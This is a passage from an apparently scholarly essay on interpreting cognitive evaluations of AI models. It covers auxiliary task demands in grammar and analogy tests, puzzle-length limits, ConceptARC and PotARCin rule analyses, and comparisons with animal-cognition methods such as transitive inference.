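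*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) objects to the evidence for that description. Much of that evidence comes from benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict the behaviour and brain activity of people and monkeys looking at images. In one study it uses, experimenters recorded neurons in two macaques viewing objects in many sizes, positions and orientations. Brain-Score gives a network a single number for how well it predicts these recordings, which cannot show whether the network and the monkeys deal with size in the same way. Another study compared photographs with line drawings to test how much shape matters, and Brain-Score averages over that comparison too.

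One system can accurately predict another without working the same way. Bowers and colleagues repeat Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock that perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical one. To find out whether two systems work alike, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time and compare the effects. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes a test that keeps the parts of an image the same but reverses their relation, so that the part that was above is now below. People change their classification but the network does not, although it had seemed to do as well as people until then.

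Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend the networks as a general framework for psychology, in which researchers can study human cognition broadly while still examining individual phenomena. That is a good reason to keep using and extending the networks, but it does not show that any particular one sees as people do. Researchers who believe that one does must still compare it with people in controlled experiments.

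The same applies to claims about humanlike reasoning. François Chollet designed ARC, the puzzle collection that ConceptARC is modelled on, around assumptions as close as possible to innate human ones, and argued that it could measure "a humanlike form of general fluid intelligence". Beger and colleagues can therefore reasonably check whether high-scoring models use the concepts that people use. They do not count a rule as incorrect because it differs from the intended one, so they avoid mechanistic chauvinism in this respect. They also describe the models' unintended rules as less generalisable, but this is a claim about ability, and it needs more support than the fact that the rules differ from people's.

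### Working with models that have other concepts

People who work with a model have a practical reason to care whether it shares their concepts. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour code, and removing the two that came first. This rule fitted all the examples, so someone who had seen the model handle only those would have had no warning that its answer for the new grid would be wrong.

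Beger and colleagues think models must grasp the abstractions people use if they are to generalise and explain their reasoning in ways people can understand. They accept that reasoning unlike a human's is sometimes desirable, for example when a system looks for new patterns in protein sequences.

This is a sensible argument for work that people and models share, although Beger and colleagues did not measure how well people work with models of either kind. People in such a team need to know what the model will do in a new case, and shared concepts are only one way to achieve that. A shepherd learns from experience what her dog will do, without assuming that it thinks as she does. Partial likeness could even make matters worse. If a model nearly always generalises as people would, its users may stop checking its work and miss the cases where it doesn't.

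### Likeness, ability and reliance

People who argue about the human standard can easily confuse three questions: whether a system is like us, whether it can do something, and whether we can rely on it. Clocks show how the answers can differ. A digital clock works very differently inside from a mechanical one, but it can still keep time. A clock that is always ten minutes fast shows the wrong time, but its owner can rely on it by subtracting ten minutes. A clock that sometimes stops without warning may keep perfect time while it runs, but nobody should depend on it to catch a train.

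For an AI system, each question needs its own evidence and gives people a different role in the test:

| Question | Useful evidence | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Is it like us? | The same controlled changes have the same effects on people and the system | They are the standard of comparison |
| Is it able? | It succeeds on new cases that defeat shortcuts, under fair conditions | They suggest what to test, but the system need not use their method |
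| Can we rely on it? | It does well enough in the intended use, and users can foresee its mistakes | They are the users whose expectations have to be right |

A psychologist who wants to use a model in place of human volunteers needs to know whether it is like them, including in the mistakes it makes. A doctor with an unusual patient doesn't need that likeness, because a model that reasons strangely can still help her if it gets such cases right and she can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

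## What a failed test shows

A failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability only to the extent that a model with the ability would have passed. Researchers who disagree about a failure usually disagree about whether something else in the test could have caused it. They have attributed language models' failures to questions about grammar, missing instructions, counting, and limits on answer length. Experiments have supported some of these explanations, but others are still guesses.

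### Asking about grammar or measuring it

"Every child has studied" is good English, and "every child have studied" is not. To test whether a language model has learnt the difference, a researcher can ask it which sentence is better, or she can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods on pairs like this one, using six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. Comparing probabilities generally worked at least as well as asking. To answer the question, a model must have learnt the rule and be able to report what the rule implies for a particular sentence. Either could be missing, so Hu and Levy concluded that wrong answers are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule.

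Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, suspected that having to answer a question would handicap weak models most, as extra demands do with young children. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The grammar question asked for "1" or "2", and each pair of sentences appeared in both orders, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50 per cent. For predicting the last word of a passage, they again compared asking the model with reading off its probabilities. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list.

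The more demanding method generally gave lower scores. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, and this trend was statistically significant for three of the four abilities. Hu and Frank also tested one model on number patterns and word prediction at ten stages in its training, and the less demanding method detected both abilities earlier. A small model that fails when asked about grammar may therefore know the grammar but be unable to handle the question.

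The trick questions were an exception, because larger models strongly favoured the tempting wrong answers even when they could choose from a list. One question says that a chair and a coat together cost $13 and that the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer is that the coat costs $3, but it costs $1.50.

### The dispute over which measure is fair

In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models and a group of people whether English sentences were grammatically correct. The people did better, especially at recognising ungrammatical sentences. The models tended to answer yes whether or not the sentence was correct, and they often changed their answers when asked again.

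In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested. The models assigned the grammatical version a higher probability in all or nearly all pairs, except for sentences with clauses nested inside one another, on which people had scored only 47.1 per cent.

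Hu and colleagues also gave four models the exact instruction the people had received, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards yes disappeared in three. Two older models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the people. Some of the marking was doubtful. The original experimenters had counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43 per cent of participants accepted it.

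Leivada's group replied that this was a double standard. People had judged sentences one at a time, while the models only had to rank two. If probability reflects grammar, the group argued, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But the best cut-off classified only 60 per cent of the sentences correctly for one model and 58 per cent for another. The group also objected to the scoring, which had accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct answer of C. The test sentences had also been online before GPT-4 was tested, so they might have been in its training data.

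The objection about the cut-off sounds decisive, but Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why even a model that had learnt the grammar could fail to provide one. The probability of a sentence depends on its meaning as well as its grammar. In simplified form:

P(sentence) ≈ P(message) × P(this wording, errors included, given the message)

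Suppose a grammatical error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable, and people write about one moon 5,000 times as often as about several. "The moon emerge" will then be five times as probable as "the moons emerge", although only the second is grammatical. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, did rank the ungrammatical sentence higher. Comparing "the moon emerges" with "the moon emerge" largely avoids the problem, because both are most naturally about one moon.

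Hu and colleagues confirmed the pattern on large collections of sentences. When they compared randomly chosen grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the models scored the grammatical one higher at most 75 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On matched pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80 per cent of the time. The lack of a cut-off score separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences is therefore weak evidence against the models, since a model that knew the grammar would not have one either.

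Matched pairs also have a weakness, because if the two sentences differ only in grammar, any difference in probability will look like knowledge of grammar. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares different changes to the endings of sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". "Water cold" breaks a rule of grammar, "cold tears" is a strange thing to crave, and "cold laptops" makes no sense. In eight models, the nonsensical endings lowered the probability more than the ungrammatical ones did, and the strange endings lowered it by a comparable amount.

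This result rules out using low probability alone as a sign of bad grammar. It does not show that the models haven't learnt the grammar, because the 2025 theory also predicts that an absurd message will make a sentence improbable. Both sides now accept that probability reflects other things besides grammar, but still disagree about how much matched pairs can reveal.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the damaged copies, using only a language model's internal state after processing each sentence. The classifier detected real grammatical errors better than the model's own probabilities did, but was worse at detecting implausible meanings. It also generally did better than probability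 in six other languages, although it was trained only on English sentences. These models, with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, evidently contain information about grammar that their probabilities do not clearly reflect. However, a classifier can find information that a model does not use, so the result does not show how much this information affects what the models write.

The fair measure depends on the claim being tested. An editor who wants a model to check her grammar should ask it about sentences. A linguist who wants to know whether a program can learn verb agreement from text needs to compare the probabilities it assigns to matched pairs of sentences, or examine its internals, since a model could learn agreement even if the word "grammatical" never appeared in its training text. Researchers outside the company that runs a model often cannot choose between these measures, because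 the company controls access to the probabilities. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI withdrew this access for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper.

### Habits of answering yes or no

Testers who can only ask questions can still check whether the form of the answer is distorting the results. Not all language models are biased towards yes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite in English, where replacing the neutral options A and B with yes and no increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent, depending on the model.

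*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models still lean strongly towards yes and others towards no. An average score can hide this. A model that answers yes to nearly everything might get 95 per cent of the "yes" questions right and 15 per cent of the "no" questions, for an average of 55. The paper therefore compares models by the lower of the two scores, which here would be 15. It adds that testers can often remove the bias by measuring a model's preference for each answer word and correcting for it.

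Reversing the question may not be enough. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes 1.35 million trials in which ten leading models judged moral dilemmas. The experimenters separated the effects of the answer word, its position on the page and the verdict it expressed. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word and its position. Several of the newest models showed almost no bias when the question was reversed, but still leaned towards one verdict. The experimenters also let models answer freely and had another model record their decisions. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3 per cent of the decisions they both scored, so testers can separate a judgement from the format of the answer.

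### Sentences inside sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "holds" has to agree with "man", and "are" has to agree with "keys". *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 on such sentences by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms.

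The models made almost no errors on the inner verb when the inner clause was as short as "that the man holds". When the clause was three words longer, they did worse than chance in one condition, where "man" was singular and the nouns on either side were plural, as in "the keys that the man near the cabinets". They mostly favoured "hold" over the correct "holds". People had done better than chance on similar sentences in an earlier experiment in Italian.

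Lakretz and colleagues did not ask a question about grammar, so such a question cannot explain this failure. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen noticed a different inequality between the people and the models. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given the test sentences with no preparation.

*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lampinen gave models two example sentences before each test item. The 7-billion-parameter version of a model called Chinchilla did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version did better than people on almost all the structures. With eight examples, both versions improved significantly.

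The two experiments used different models, GPT-2 and Chinchilla, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the examples. The improvement from two examples to eight is cleaner evidence, because the models stayed the same. The examples are unlikely to have taught the models grammar they lacked, since two sentences are very little from which to learn how English verbs agree across nested clauses. Lampinen also noted that the two sentences contained less information than the instructions given to people. The claim that people are better than language models at these sentences has not held up. Lappin cites a more recent view that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they can retain far more of a long sentence.

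### Analogies in an altered alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 four sets of analogy problems, including letter puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to?" (the answer is *pqrt*). According to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, GPT-3 scored higher than people on three of the sets and close to them on the fourth.

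Lewis and Mitchell used invented alphabets to test whether GPT models have a general ability to reason by analogy. Suppose that *b* and *u* trade places, so that the alphabet begins *a, u, c, d* and later runs *s, t, b, v*. If *auc* changes to *aud*, then *stb* should change to *stv*. People still did well on such puzzles, but the models' scores dropped, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models lacked this ability.

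Webb and colleagues replied in 2024 that the altered puzzles require counting. As Millière and Rathkopf summarise the argument, a model has to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and the models of the time could not count reliably without help, such as a tool for running Python. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can glance back at the printed alphabet.

The counting explanation is plausible but incomplete. Lewis and Mitchell also altered number puzzles and analogies between stories, and in most cases the GPT models' performance again fell more than people's did. The story analogies don't require counting through an alphabet. Success with a Python tool would not prove that counting was the obstacle either, because the program might work out the whole answer instead of only counting.

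There is better evidence for a similar excuse in arithmetic. A language model receives common groups of digits, such as "100" or "99", as single tokens, which makes it hard to line up the digits in a sum such as 100100100 + 999999. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) reports that models do much better when testers reduce this problem. The sums are just as hard, so the earlier failures overstated the models' weakness at arithmetic.

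The analogy dispute concerns models that are now several generations old. Models that write out long chains of intermediate steps may do better at the counting, but a higher score from one of them would not settle why GPT-3 failed.

### Puzzles too long to write out

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they gave reasoning models puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved short versions, but beyond a certain length their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had a basic limit.

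Critics replied that some of the longer solutions would not fit within the models' output limit. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take at least 32,767. A model that can write 64,000 tokens has fewer than two tokens for each move, which is too few to name a disc and a peg. Critics also found that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but the experiment still scored the models' answers to them as failures.

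Failing an impossible puzzle reveals nothing about a solver, so those items should simply go. The limit on length excuses less. At ten tokens a move, the solution for ten discs needs about 10,000 tokens, which fits easily. A failure there needs another explanation, and small slips could provide one. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect solution is:

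| Discs | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.999³¹ ≈ 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

Accuracy can therefore collapse even though the model handles each move as well as before. Some critics suggested asking for a short program that generates the moves. That shortens the answer, but it also changes what the test measures, because textbooks have printed such programs for decades and a model may just recall one. A better test would be a puzzle with unfamiliar rules and a short solution that is hard to find.

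### One model with two scores

An AI system includes both a model and what van Duijn and colleagues call a "harness", the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of a task. Suppose that people can solve every puzzle in an interactive test, and that a model with a standard harness solves 60 per cent of them. The model's developer then supplies its own harness, with special features for managing context (the text the model works from at a given moment), and the same model solves nearly all the puzzles.

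The lower score makes sense for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the same standard harness. It is less clearly fair for comparing models with people, because human players use their own memories, which developed along with the rest of their minds. If the standard harness drops information that the model needs, the model's failures resemble those of a player who has to forget her earlier moves.

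The higher score is fairer for this purpose if the developer's features only preserve what the model has already found out. If they also highlight the relevant information, they may contribute to the solution, and the credit belongs to the whole system. Testers could check this by giving the model a plain record of every move instead of the features, and giving people the same record. Either way, the lower score is poor evidence that the model lacks the abilities needed for the remaining puzzles, since it solved nearly all of them with different software around it.

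### When excuses run out

Researchers who compare animal species have faced the same problem. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. He argued that whenever one species failed where another succeeded, researchers had not ruled out contextual factors, such as poor eyesight, a weak appetite for the reward or difficulty making the required response. He therefore proposed the null hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence.

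Macphail was right to demand that researchers exclude these factors. But the lack of proof that two species differ is not evidence that they are equal, so an evidentialist would reject his null hypothesis, as they would other defaults. Someone who reasoned this way about language models could credit them with any ability they had failed to show.

In the 1960s, M. E. Bitterman had suggested a way to rule out such factors. Suppose a fish fails a task that a rat can learn, and someone blames the fish's lack of hunger. An experimenter cannot make the two animals equally hungry, because a day without food affects them differently. Bitterman's method, which he called control by systematic variation, is to test fish at many levels of hunger. If they fail at every level, hunger does not explain the difference.

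The cause of a failure is much easier to test in a language model. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat an internal processing step as many times as the tester chooses before it answers. In one test item, someone had put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks" as the thing that was too big, but with more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". Only the number of repetitions had changed, so too little computation explains the mistake. That explanation would have failed if the model had favoured "jars" at every setting.

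Varying one factor at a time can miss obstacles that must be removed together. A model may improve only when given both examples and extra computation, for instance. Five factors with three settings each make 3⁵ = 243 combinations. A tester can try them all, but some may succeed by luck. If a model without the ability has a 5 per cent chance of passing each version, it will pass about 12 of the 243 on average. Testers should repeat any success on new items before accepting it.

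Blaming a failure on a particular factor is no longer a good excuse once testers have varied that factor widely, alone and in likely combinations with others, and the system still fails. Someone can still blame an unknown factor, but they could say that about any failure, so it gives no particular reason to doubt this one.

### How to test an excuse

The dispute about altered alphabets shows how a fair test of an excuse could work. The procedure has four steps:

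1. Name the factor in advance. Here it is the difficulty of finding which letter comes next in an unfamiliar order. If the model's defenders can choose the factor after seeing the results, they can pick whichever version happened to succeed.
2. Remove that factor and nothing else. The tester can print a list with each puzzle saying which letter follows which: *u* follows *a*, *c* follows *u*, and so on. The model no longer has to count, but it still has to discover the rule and apply it to new letters. In a control condition, the puzzles come with an equally long list that doesn't help, such as the capital form of each letter.
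3. Give people the same lists. If the useful list helps them as much as it helps the model, both had faced the obstacle, and it does not explain why the model did worse.
4. Predict the results, including those that would count against the excuse.

For puzzles in which the last letter moves forward by one, the two explanations predict:

| Puzzle | If counting was the obstacle | If the model can only use the familiar alphabet |
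|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alphabet | High score | High score |
| Altered alphabet | Low score | Low score |
| Altered alphabet with capital letters listed | Low score | Low score |
| Altered alphabet with next letters listed | High score | Low score |

Only the last row can distinguish between them. A low score there would mean that counting was not the main obstacle. A high score would support Webb's explanation of the letter puzzles, but researchers would still have to explain why the GPT models also did worse on the altered stories.

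## What a passed test shows

Passing a test is good evidence of understanding if a system without that understanding would probably have failed. Test designers tend to judge this by imagining how a person might guess or cheat, but a language model can succeed in ways that no person would try. To find out how a model succeeded, researchers can ask it to explain its answers, make it use the same knowledge in other ways, or change the test so that likely shortcuts give wrong answers.

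### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In late 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 model solved 76 per cent of a set of ARC puzzles at a low-effort setting and 88 per cent at a high-effort one. People had averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set. Chollet, who created ARC, called the result "a genuine breakthrough". Beger and colleagues wanted to know whether such models were using the concepts the puzzles were meant to test.

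They chose ConceptARC because its puzzles are simpler. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes a collection of puzzles that people should find fairly easy and that test whether a solver can apply one concept in many settings. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle, for 480 tasks in total.

Three models received the grids either as rows of digits or as images, and had to return a rule in words along with the answer. In an earlier experiment, people had seen images, drawn their answers and described their rules. At medium reasoning effort, the percentages of correct answers were:

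| Solver | Grids as text | Grids as images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

These scores alone would suggest that o3 understands the concepts slightly better than people do when the tasks are given as digits, but barely understands them when the tasks are given as pictures.

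The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. An "intended" rule captures the concept the puzzle was designed around, an "unintended" rule fits the examples in some other way, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit them. Four people sorted a sample of 192 rules independently, and on average any two of them agreed on about 85 per cent. For correct answers, with the models using text and Python, the percentages were:

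| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| People | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The human figures leave out about 19 per cent of the rules, which were missing or too unclear to classify. If every one had concealed a shortcut, only 74 per cent of people's correct answers would have come with an intended rule, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but the true difference may be smaller than the table shows.

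A model could also solve a puzzle one way and describe another. When the researchers compared each rule a model gave with the grid it produced, the two matched in 92 to 98 per cent of the text cases, depending on the model. But this check can't show whether a model sometimes found the answer first and then wrote a rule to fit it.

### Accuracy can mislead in both directions

The published percentages also make it possible to work out how often a model stated the intended rule, whether or not its answer was right. With Python available, the percentages of all 480 tasks are:

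| Model and format | Correct answer | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57 |
| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14.4 |

With text, accuracy overstates how well o3 and Gemini found the intended concepts. Beger and colleagues conclude this about text in general, but it doesn't hold for Claude's total. Claude answered about 11 per cent of the tasks correctly without an intended rule and about 13 per cent wrongly despite having one, so the two errors nearly cancelled out.

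When the tasks were presented as images, accuracy understated how well all three models reasoned abstractly. They often misjudged the size of a grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused colours. Such visual errors affected about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. Visual perception is an auxiliary factor in a test of abstract reasoning, but someone who wants a robot to tidy shelves would have to count it as part of the ability.

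### The shape at the bottom of the stack

One ConceptARC task shows overlapping shapes, and the solver has to recognise which is at the bottom. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them.

Suppose a blue square of 3 × 3 cells lies on top of a red square of 5 × 5. The blue square hides nine red cells, so red has 16 visible cells in a rectangle of 25, a density of 0.64. Blue fills its own rectangle and has a density of 1. The rule correctly picks red as the bottom shape because covering a shape lowers its density.

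Suppose the blue square is replaced with a blue plus sign of five cells. Red has 20 visible cells out of 25, a density of 0.8, while blue has five out of nine, or about 0.56. The rule picks blue, although blue is on top.

Claude's rule fitted all the examples in the real task and would have worked on the task's other test grids too, so a tester would learn nothing by adding more grids of the same kind. She would have to include shapes whose density is low for some other reason. Similarly, the ten test grids per puzzle that Mondorf and colleagues used can expose a rule that fails on ordinary grids, but not a shortcut that works on all ten.

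### When an unintended rule is a fault

More than one rule fits any small set of examples. Chollet's puzzles rely on the solver preferring a simple combination of basic human concepts, and a model that chooses a different rule consistent with the examples has made no logical mistake.

Unintended rules vary a lot in quality. In a task about "above and below", o3 relied on the code numbers of the colours. The colour that overwrote the other had the higher number in both examples, but only by an accident of the encoding. In a task about "inside and outside", Gemini changed magenta cells to black if they touched an empty region that reached the edge of the grid. This rule would miss the centre of a solid 3 × 3 block, which touches only other magenta cells. But "connected to the edge" is close to what "outside" means on a grid, and a small repair would make the rule work for blocks of any size.

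An unintended rule is therefore best judged by whether it keeps working, which can be estimated roughly from Beger and colleagues' figures. On text puzzles, o3's answers were correct about 96 per cent of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55 per cent of the time when it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95 and 54 per cent for Gemini, and 77 and 36 per cent for Claude. This supports the researchers' description of the unintended rules as less general.

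The comparison is limited because the answer key came from the intended rules. A wrong answer shows that the model's rule and the designer's rule gave different answers on the new grid, and in a puzzle the designer's answer is correct by definition. Outside puzzles, correctness depends on the facts. A model that diagnoses illnesses by an unexpected rule may do better than one that uses the textbook rule, and only the patients' later histories will show which was right.

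Some unintended rules may also arise because the solver saw few examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on three examples of each of their 1,600 puzzles, and it solved all ten test grids for only 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each puzzle, the same kind of network solved all ten for 58 per cent. This network is not a language model, but the result suggests that extra examples can eliminate many partial rules.

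### Changing the encoding and the puzzles

If o3 and its rivals were exploiting the digits that stood for colours, removing the digits should lower their accuracy. In a small preliminary test of a later model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as a question mark for 1 and a hash sign for 4. In two runs on the original ARC puzzles, the model's accuracy fell from 77 and 81 per cent with digits to 63 and 67 per cent with symbols. It also fell on the harder puzzles of ARC's second edition.

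The researchers conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual encoding. That may be so, but the drop may also have occurred because rows of punctuation are unusual input and may break into tokens less conveniently. A better control would keep the digits and change which colour each one stands for. If accuracy held up, the strange symbols would be the likelier cause of the drop. If it fell just as far, the model had probably learnt something about particular digits.

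Another check is to test models on entirely new puzzles. The eight openly available reasoning models in Mondorf and colleagues' experiments averaged 54 per cent on ConceptARC and 31 per cent on the new collection. Contamination could explain the difference, because ConceptARC has long been public, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, in ConceptARC's counting puzzles the solver typically draws the total as a separate bar, whereas in the new ones the total appears as coloured stripes over the grid. Testing people on both collections would show how much of the drop comes from difficulty.

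Mondorf and colleagues also recorded a model's internal state after it had read the examples for each puzzle, then checked which puzzles produced similar states. In one model, Qwen3.5-27B, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, produced more similar states than two that required different operations in up to 73 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. For puzzles that shared a ConceptARC concept, the figure at the same point in the model was about 65 per cent. The grouping by operation barely weakened when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the states reflected more than appearance. Nobody has yet shown that the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

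### Using one rule in five ways

By 2026 the best models had almost reached the top of the scale on the original ARC puzzles, and other researchers had moved on to harder editions. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, kept the old puzzles and asked for more. A model that has learnt a rule should be able to use it in five ways:

1. **Definition:** write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid.
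2. **Classification:** say which of five before-and-after pairs follow the rule, with no mistakes.
3. **Constrained generation:** invent a new pair that follows it.
4. **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
5. **Inversion:** given an "after" grid, supply a "before" grid that could have produced it.

If the rule is "return the middle cell" and the output is a single red cell, any line of odd length with red in the middle is a correct inversion. The benchmark's name alludes to "Potemkin understanding", a term Marina Mancoridis and colleagues introduced in 2025 for passing a test while failing closely related questions that anyone who understood the subject could answer.

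The researchers tested five models on 400 public ARC puzzles and on 50 new ones that they made themselves. The table compares the usual test, a single answer grid, with passing all five uses, as percentages:

| Model | Public puzzles: usual test | Public puzzles: all five uses | New puzzles: usual test | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84 | 47 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 58 | 45 | 4 |
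| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 38 | 64 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63 | 39 | 17 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73 | 21 | 24 | 1 |

The usual test can rank models incorrectly. Kimi had the lowest score on that test for the public puzzles but matched Claude on the five uses. The drop on the new puzzles is harder to interpret because the researchers estimate that those puzzles are more difficult than the public ones.

Part of the drop from one test to five is arithmetic. A model with an 85 per cent chance of passing each use, independently of the others, would pass all five about 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵). To separate this effect from a real gap in understanding, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every use and tested it again. At least one failure appeared in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different uses and in 20.2 per cent of trials that repeated a single use five times.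 Most of these failures therefore came from ordinary unreliability, and varying the uses added about five percentage points.

The researchers also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. On the public puzzles, when a model had written a correct program but got another use of the rule wrong, the program agreed with the wrong answer in only 21 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The error rate after a correct program is better evidence that a model can write down a rule and still fail to apply it. By the published counts, models that had written a correct program for a public puzzle misjudged about 7 per cent of the pairs they had to classify, and failed at about 16 per cent of the new pairs they had to invent and 10 per cent of the inversions. On the new puzzles, these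 figures rise to about 19, 40 and 30 per cent.

We don't know how much better people would do, because nobody has measured how many would pass all five uses. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one of its author's colleagues solved it. It risks anthropofabulation to assume that anyone who understands a rule would pass all five uses. The models also mostly ran at low effort. Claude's score on the five uses fell from 38 to 22 per cent when it had no allowance for thinking, so a larger allowance might raise the other models' scores.

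### Inferring an order

Psychologists who study animals have long had to separate reasoning from learned associations, and transitive inference is one of their standard cases. Someone who learns that Ann is taller than Bea, and Bea taller than Cat, can infer that Ann is taller than Cat. Among other papers, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends *Principles of animal cognition for LLM evaluations* by Rane and colleagues (2025), which uses transitive inference as its case study.

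In the usual animal experiment, the subject sees two of five pictures (A to E) at a time and gets food for choosing the right one. A is right when paired with B, B when paired with C, C with D, and D with E. The experimenter then presents a pair that the subject has never seen together. B and D make a better test than A and E, because A has always been right and E has always been wrong. If each training pair appears ten times and the subject always chooses correctly, B and D have each been right in 10 of their 20 appearances, so a count of successes doesn't favour either. A subject that has worked out the order should choose B.

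An association could still produce that choice. B appeared alongside A, which always brought food, and may have become attractive as a result, while D appeared alongside E, which never brought food. Unequal training makes it harder to pass the test by counting successes. After 30 extra trials with D and E, D has been the correct choice in 40 of its 50 appearances, and B still in 10 of its 20. A subject that goes by success rates should now prefer D, and one that uses the order should still choose B. Choosing B wouldn't rule out every associative explanation, though, because B is still associated with A.

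A similar test for a language model would put the comparisons in the prompt and use invented names, so that the model could not recall the answer from training, as it might with the heights of famous mountains. The tester can shuffle the sentences, change "taller" to "shorter" in some of them, and repeat "D is taller than E" many times. The test should also include relations that do not carry over. If Vop likes Zim and Zim likes Dax, Vop may or may not like Dax. A model that answers "yes" is linking the names regardless of what the relation means, and its correct answers about "taller" deserve less credit.

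### Reading minds or reading behaviour

The same problem is harder to solve when the ability is theory of mind. Chimpanzees have had some success competing for food that a rival can't see, and many researchers took this as a sign that chimpanzees know what others see. Povinelli objected that a chimpanzee can learn what a rival has seen only by noticing something visible, such as the rival facing the food. It could then rely on the rule that rivals go for food they were facing, without thinking about the rival's mind. A similar rule could use any other visible sign of seeing, so more experiments of the same kind would not settle the dispute.

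Povinelli and others proposed getting round this by giving the animal private experience that helps only if it applies that experience to somebody else. In 2019 a group led by Fumihiro Kano did this with great apes. Some apes became familiar with a barrier they could not see through. Others had one that looked the same from a distance but was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched a film in which a person was behind such a barrier while somebody moved an object. Apes that knew the barrier as opaque, unlike the others, tended to look at the object's old location, as if they expected the person to search there.

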